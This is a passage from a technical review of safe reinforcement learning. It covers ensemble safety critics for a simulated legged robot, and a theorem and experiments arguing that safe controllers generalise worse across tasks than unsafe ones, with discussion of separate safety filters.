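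As with a conservative critic, this caution is a particular problem under a new reward, because the agent can't collect the data that would show that unfamiliar states are safe. Unlike SOOPER, a filter with a frozen model never becomes less cautious.

The method also depends on the new situation looking different from those in training. If a stiff bag looked exactly like a soft one, all the networks would receive familiar inputs and probably make the same wrong prediction, at least until the bag moved in an unexpected way.

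### A walking robot on uneven ground

Ju and colleagues' receding-horizon critic also uses disagreement between networks. They trained it for a simulated Unitree Go2 on flat ground, with randomised physics, and tested it on uneven ground and with pushes twice as strong. The critic averages only the lowest 40 per cent of its networks' estimates, or two of five. If the estimated probabilities of staying upright are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the critic returns 0.5.

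As the robot's policy improves, falls become rare, and a critic that trains mainly on recent experience could lose its ability to recognise them. Ju and colleagues therefore store unsafe examples separately and draw 80 per cent of each training batch from them.

On uneven ground, the pessimistic estimate dropped before the robot fell, and disagreement between the networks rose in unfamiliar situations. In one example run, the filter corrected the robot's actions mainly during these periods. The next table compares how the critic and SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots, perform when the robot is pushed. The control loop runs at 50 steps per second.

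| Measure | Critic, flat | Critic, uneven | SafeFall, flat | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning before a fall (steps) | 30.0 | 24.8 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| Falls that the predictor missed | 8.0% | 17.6% | 16.8% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes with a false alarm | 7.4% | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 61.6% | 58.0% | 62.0% | 54.8% |

The average warning shortened from 0.6 to 0.5 seconds on uneven ground, which is still useful for a robot that corrects its actions 50 times a second. The share of missed falls more than doubled. These figures are better for comparing predictors than for estimating absolute rates, because an accuracy of 62 per cent is inconsistent with error rates of 7 and 8 per cent.

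Ju and colleagues plot the complete system's success rates but don't give the numbers. An ordinary policy trained with randomised physics failed rapidly even when noise disturbed its actions only occasionally. Policies with a safety filter succeeded much more often, and the receding-horizon critic generally did best, especially on uneven ground. All the methods got worse as pushes became more frequent, but the receding-horizon critic kept the highest success rate.

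Looking further ahead helped only up to a point. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and intervened too often in unfamiliar conditions. (The published list of settings gives a horizon of 5 steps, which conflicts with this recommendation.)

The team also tried a critic that rates only states and uses the simulator's standard physics to predict the next state. On uneven ground with strong pushes, this prediction sometimes falsely indicated danger, and the filter intervened unnecessarily. A critic that rates the state and action together doesn't need this prediction. It performed better under pushes but worse when action noise was frequent.

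The two research teams respond to uncertainty in partly opposite ways. Seo and colleagues forbid a step when their networks disagree too much. Ju and colleagues' filter allows a larger violation of its safety condition when disagreement is high, although its pessimistic average has the opposite effect. With Ju and colleagues' settings, this leniency should be small unless the action has almost no effect on the critic's estimate.

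### Is safe behaviour inherently harder to generalise?

In these experiments the dynamics or the surroundings changed, while the agent's goal mostly stayed the same. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that safety also carries over badly from one task to another, even when the agent behaves perfectly on every training task. Their agent receives a description of the task and learns by imitating a teacher. They claim that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than unsafe behaviour does, which makes it harder to infer for a task outside the training set.

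Their theory concerns a linear system with a quadratic reward:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t, \qquad r_t = -x_t^\top Q x_t - u_t^\top R u_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the deviation from the desired state, $u_t$ the control and $w_t$ a disturbance. The matrix $Q$ sets the penalty for each deviation and defines the task, while $R$ sets the penalty for control effort and stays fixed.

If the disturbances are random and average to zero, the best controller multiplies the state by a matrix $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$. A safe controller, $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$, is defined here as one that gets the best possible reward under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. Control engineers call this $H_\infty$-robustness.

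The Lipschitz constant of such a mapping is the largest ratio between a change in the controller and the change in the task that caused it:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \neq Q_2} \frac{\lVert K(Q_1) - K(Q_2) \rVert}{\lVert Q_1 - Q_2 \rVert}.$$

If two tasks differ by 0.1, a constant of 2 means that their controllers differ by at most 0.2. With a constant of 100, they could differ by 10, and knowing the right controller for one task would reveal little about the other. The main theorem states that

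$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A \rVert\,\big(2 + 4\lVert B \rVert^2 \lVert R^{-1} \rVert\big)}\; \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the largest effects of $A$ and $B$ and the smallest control cost coincide in a single direction.

The theorem has three technical conditions. The system must return towards zero quickly even without control. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ must be symmetric and commute with one another and with $R$, which splits the system into independent one-dimensional parts. Finally, in at least one of the directions that determine $\alpha$, both $A$ and $D$ must have some effect.

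The first condition is strict. If $B$ and $R$ both have size 1, $\lVert A \rVert$ must be below 0.26, so an undisturbed deviation has to shrink by about three quarters at every step. With $\alpha = 1$, the factor in the theorem is then $1/(6\lVert A \rVert)$. The theorem proves that the safe mapping is steeper at $\lVert A \rVert = 0.1$, where the factor is 1.67, but not at 0.2, where it is 0.83. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge such cases but report that the safe constant was consistently larger in their numerical tests, even when the conditions didn't hold.

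### A one-dimensional example

A calculation with one state variable, which is not in the paper, shows where the difference comes from. Let $A = 0.2$ and $B = D = R = 1$, and let the task be a number $q$ between 0 and 1. The safe controller's gain, which is how strongly it corrects a deviation, is $\min\{q/(1-A),\, A\}$.

| Task $q$ | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain without safety | 0 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.101 |
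| Gain with safety | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The ordinary controller is designed for disturbances that are unrelated from one step to the next, and 80 per cent of any deviation disappears by itself at the next step, so the controller corrects little. The safe controller is designed for a steady push in one direction, which doesn't disappear, so its gain rises six times as steeply at first.

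If an agent learns the correct gains for $q = 0$ and $q = 1$ and interpolates linearly between them, its error at $q = 0.16$ is about 14 times as large for the safe controller (0.168) as for the other (0.012). If it instead learns the gains for $q = 0.16$ and $q = 1$, the interpolation is exact for the safe controller and slightly wrong for the other.

The Lipschitz constant describes only the steepest part of a mapping, so a larger constant doesn't mean every unseen task is harder. Slutzky and colleagues use it as a stand-in for generalisation and list this among the limitations of the theory.

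### Imitating a careful teacher

Their experiments measure generalisation as the distance between the agent's actions and its teacher's. One experiment uses ten-dimensional linear systems. In another, a simulated quadrotor flies to a target position, and each target position is a separate task. One safe teacher avoids a fixed set of forbidden cubes, and another withstands the worst possible force up to a limit.

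| Setting and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system, safe | 2.16 | 4018 |
| Linear system, unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Quadrotor, avoids cubes | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadrotor, withstands forces | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Quadrotor, ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |

On unseen targets, the error was six to eight times larger with a safe teacher than with the unsafe one, but on training targets it was only about twice as large. In the linear system, the gap remained even when the agent knew the exact controller for every training task, with an error of 1266 for the safe teacher and 14 for the unsafe one, so more data about the same tasks wouldn't remove it. A small language model that learned customer-record tasks from a stronger one showed the same pattern, with errors on unseen tasks of 25.9 for the safe teacher and 16.9 for the unsafe one.

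Imitation errors are different from safety violations, because a quadrotor can take a different path from its teacher's and still avoid every cube, or follow the teacher closely and hit the corner of one. The experiments show that careful behaviour is harder to copy on new tasks, but imitation errors don't measure how many more accidents would result.

### Would a separate safety filter avoid the problem?

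The forbidden cubes are in the same place whatever the target is. The difficulty arises because a single network must find a path that both reaches the target and avoids the cubes. If a separate filter handled the cubes, the policy would only have to learn the easier, unsafe behaviour. A cost function or reachability filter for the cubes doesn't take the target as an input, so it doesn't need to generalise across targets. SQRL's critic only partly avoids this problem, because the policy it rates depends on the task.

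The argument for a separate filter also fails when safety depends on the task. In the linear system, safety means limiting the worst-case loss of reward, and $Q$ determines how much each deviation reduces the reward, so no filter can limit that loss without access to $Q$. The same applies to the quadrotor that must withstand forces. A fall or a collision, however, is a failure under any reward.

Even with a perfect filter, the robot may not finish its task. A quadrotor that heads straight for a target behind a cube would stay safe, but it would stop at the cube or keep turning away from it instead of flying around it. In the transfer methods described earlier, the agent keeps learning in the target task, so it could find a way around by trial and error while the filter protects it. Slutzky and colleagues study only imitation and explicitly leave out learning by interaction.

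A safety filter trained without task information can still depend heavily on a threshold that someone has to choose, and a strict threshold can keep the robot from finishing its task. In one simulation, Nakamura and colleagues had a robot arm try to lift a block without toppling its neighbours. They trained a critic of SQRL's type without any information about the task, on a policy that only minimised risk. At a threshold of 0.1, the arm toppled a block in 28 per cent of 50 attempts, and another 4 per cent ended with the task unfinished but no block toppled. At 0.05, these shares were 22 and 70 per cent. With their reachability filter, the arm toppled a block in 20 per cent of attempts and left none unfinished. Without any filter, it toppled a block in 36 per cent.

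A separate filter is also still vulnerable to new dynamics, as the M&Ms case showed. Slutzky and colleagues cite the diabetes benchmark as evidence that safety generalises badly across tasks, but the benchmark tests new patients with the same goal of keeping glucose in range. It therefore supports adapting a safety model to new dynamics, but not the claim that new tasks are inherently harder to perform safely.

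A direct test would compare a quadrotor that has an unsafe policy and one shared filter with an agent that imitates the safe teacher. It would count how often each one collides and how often it reaches unseen targets. Slutzky and colleagues did not make this comparison.
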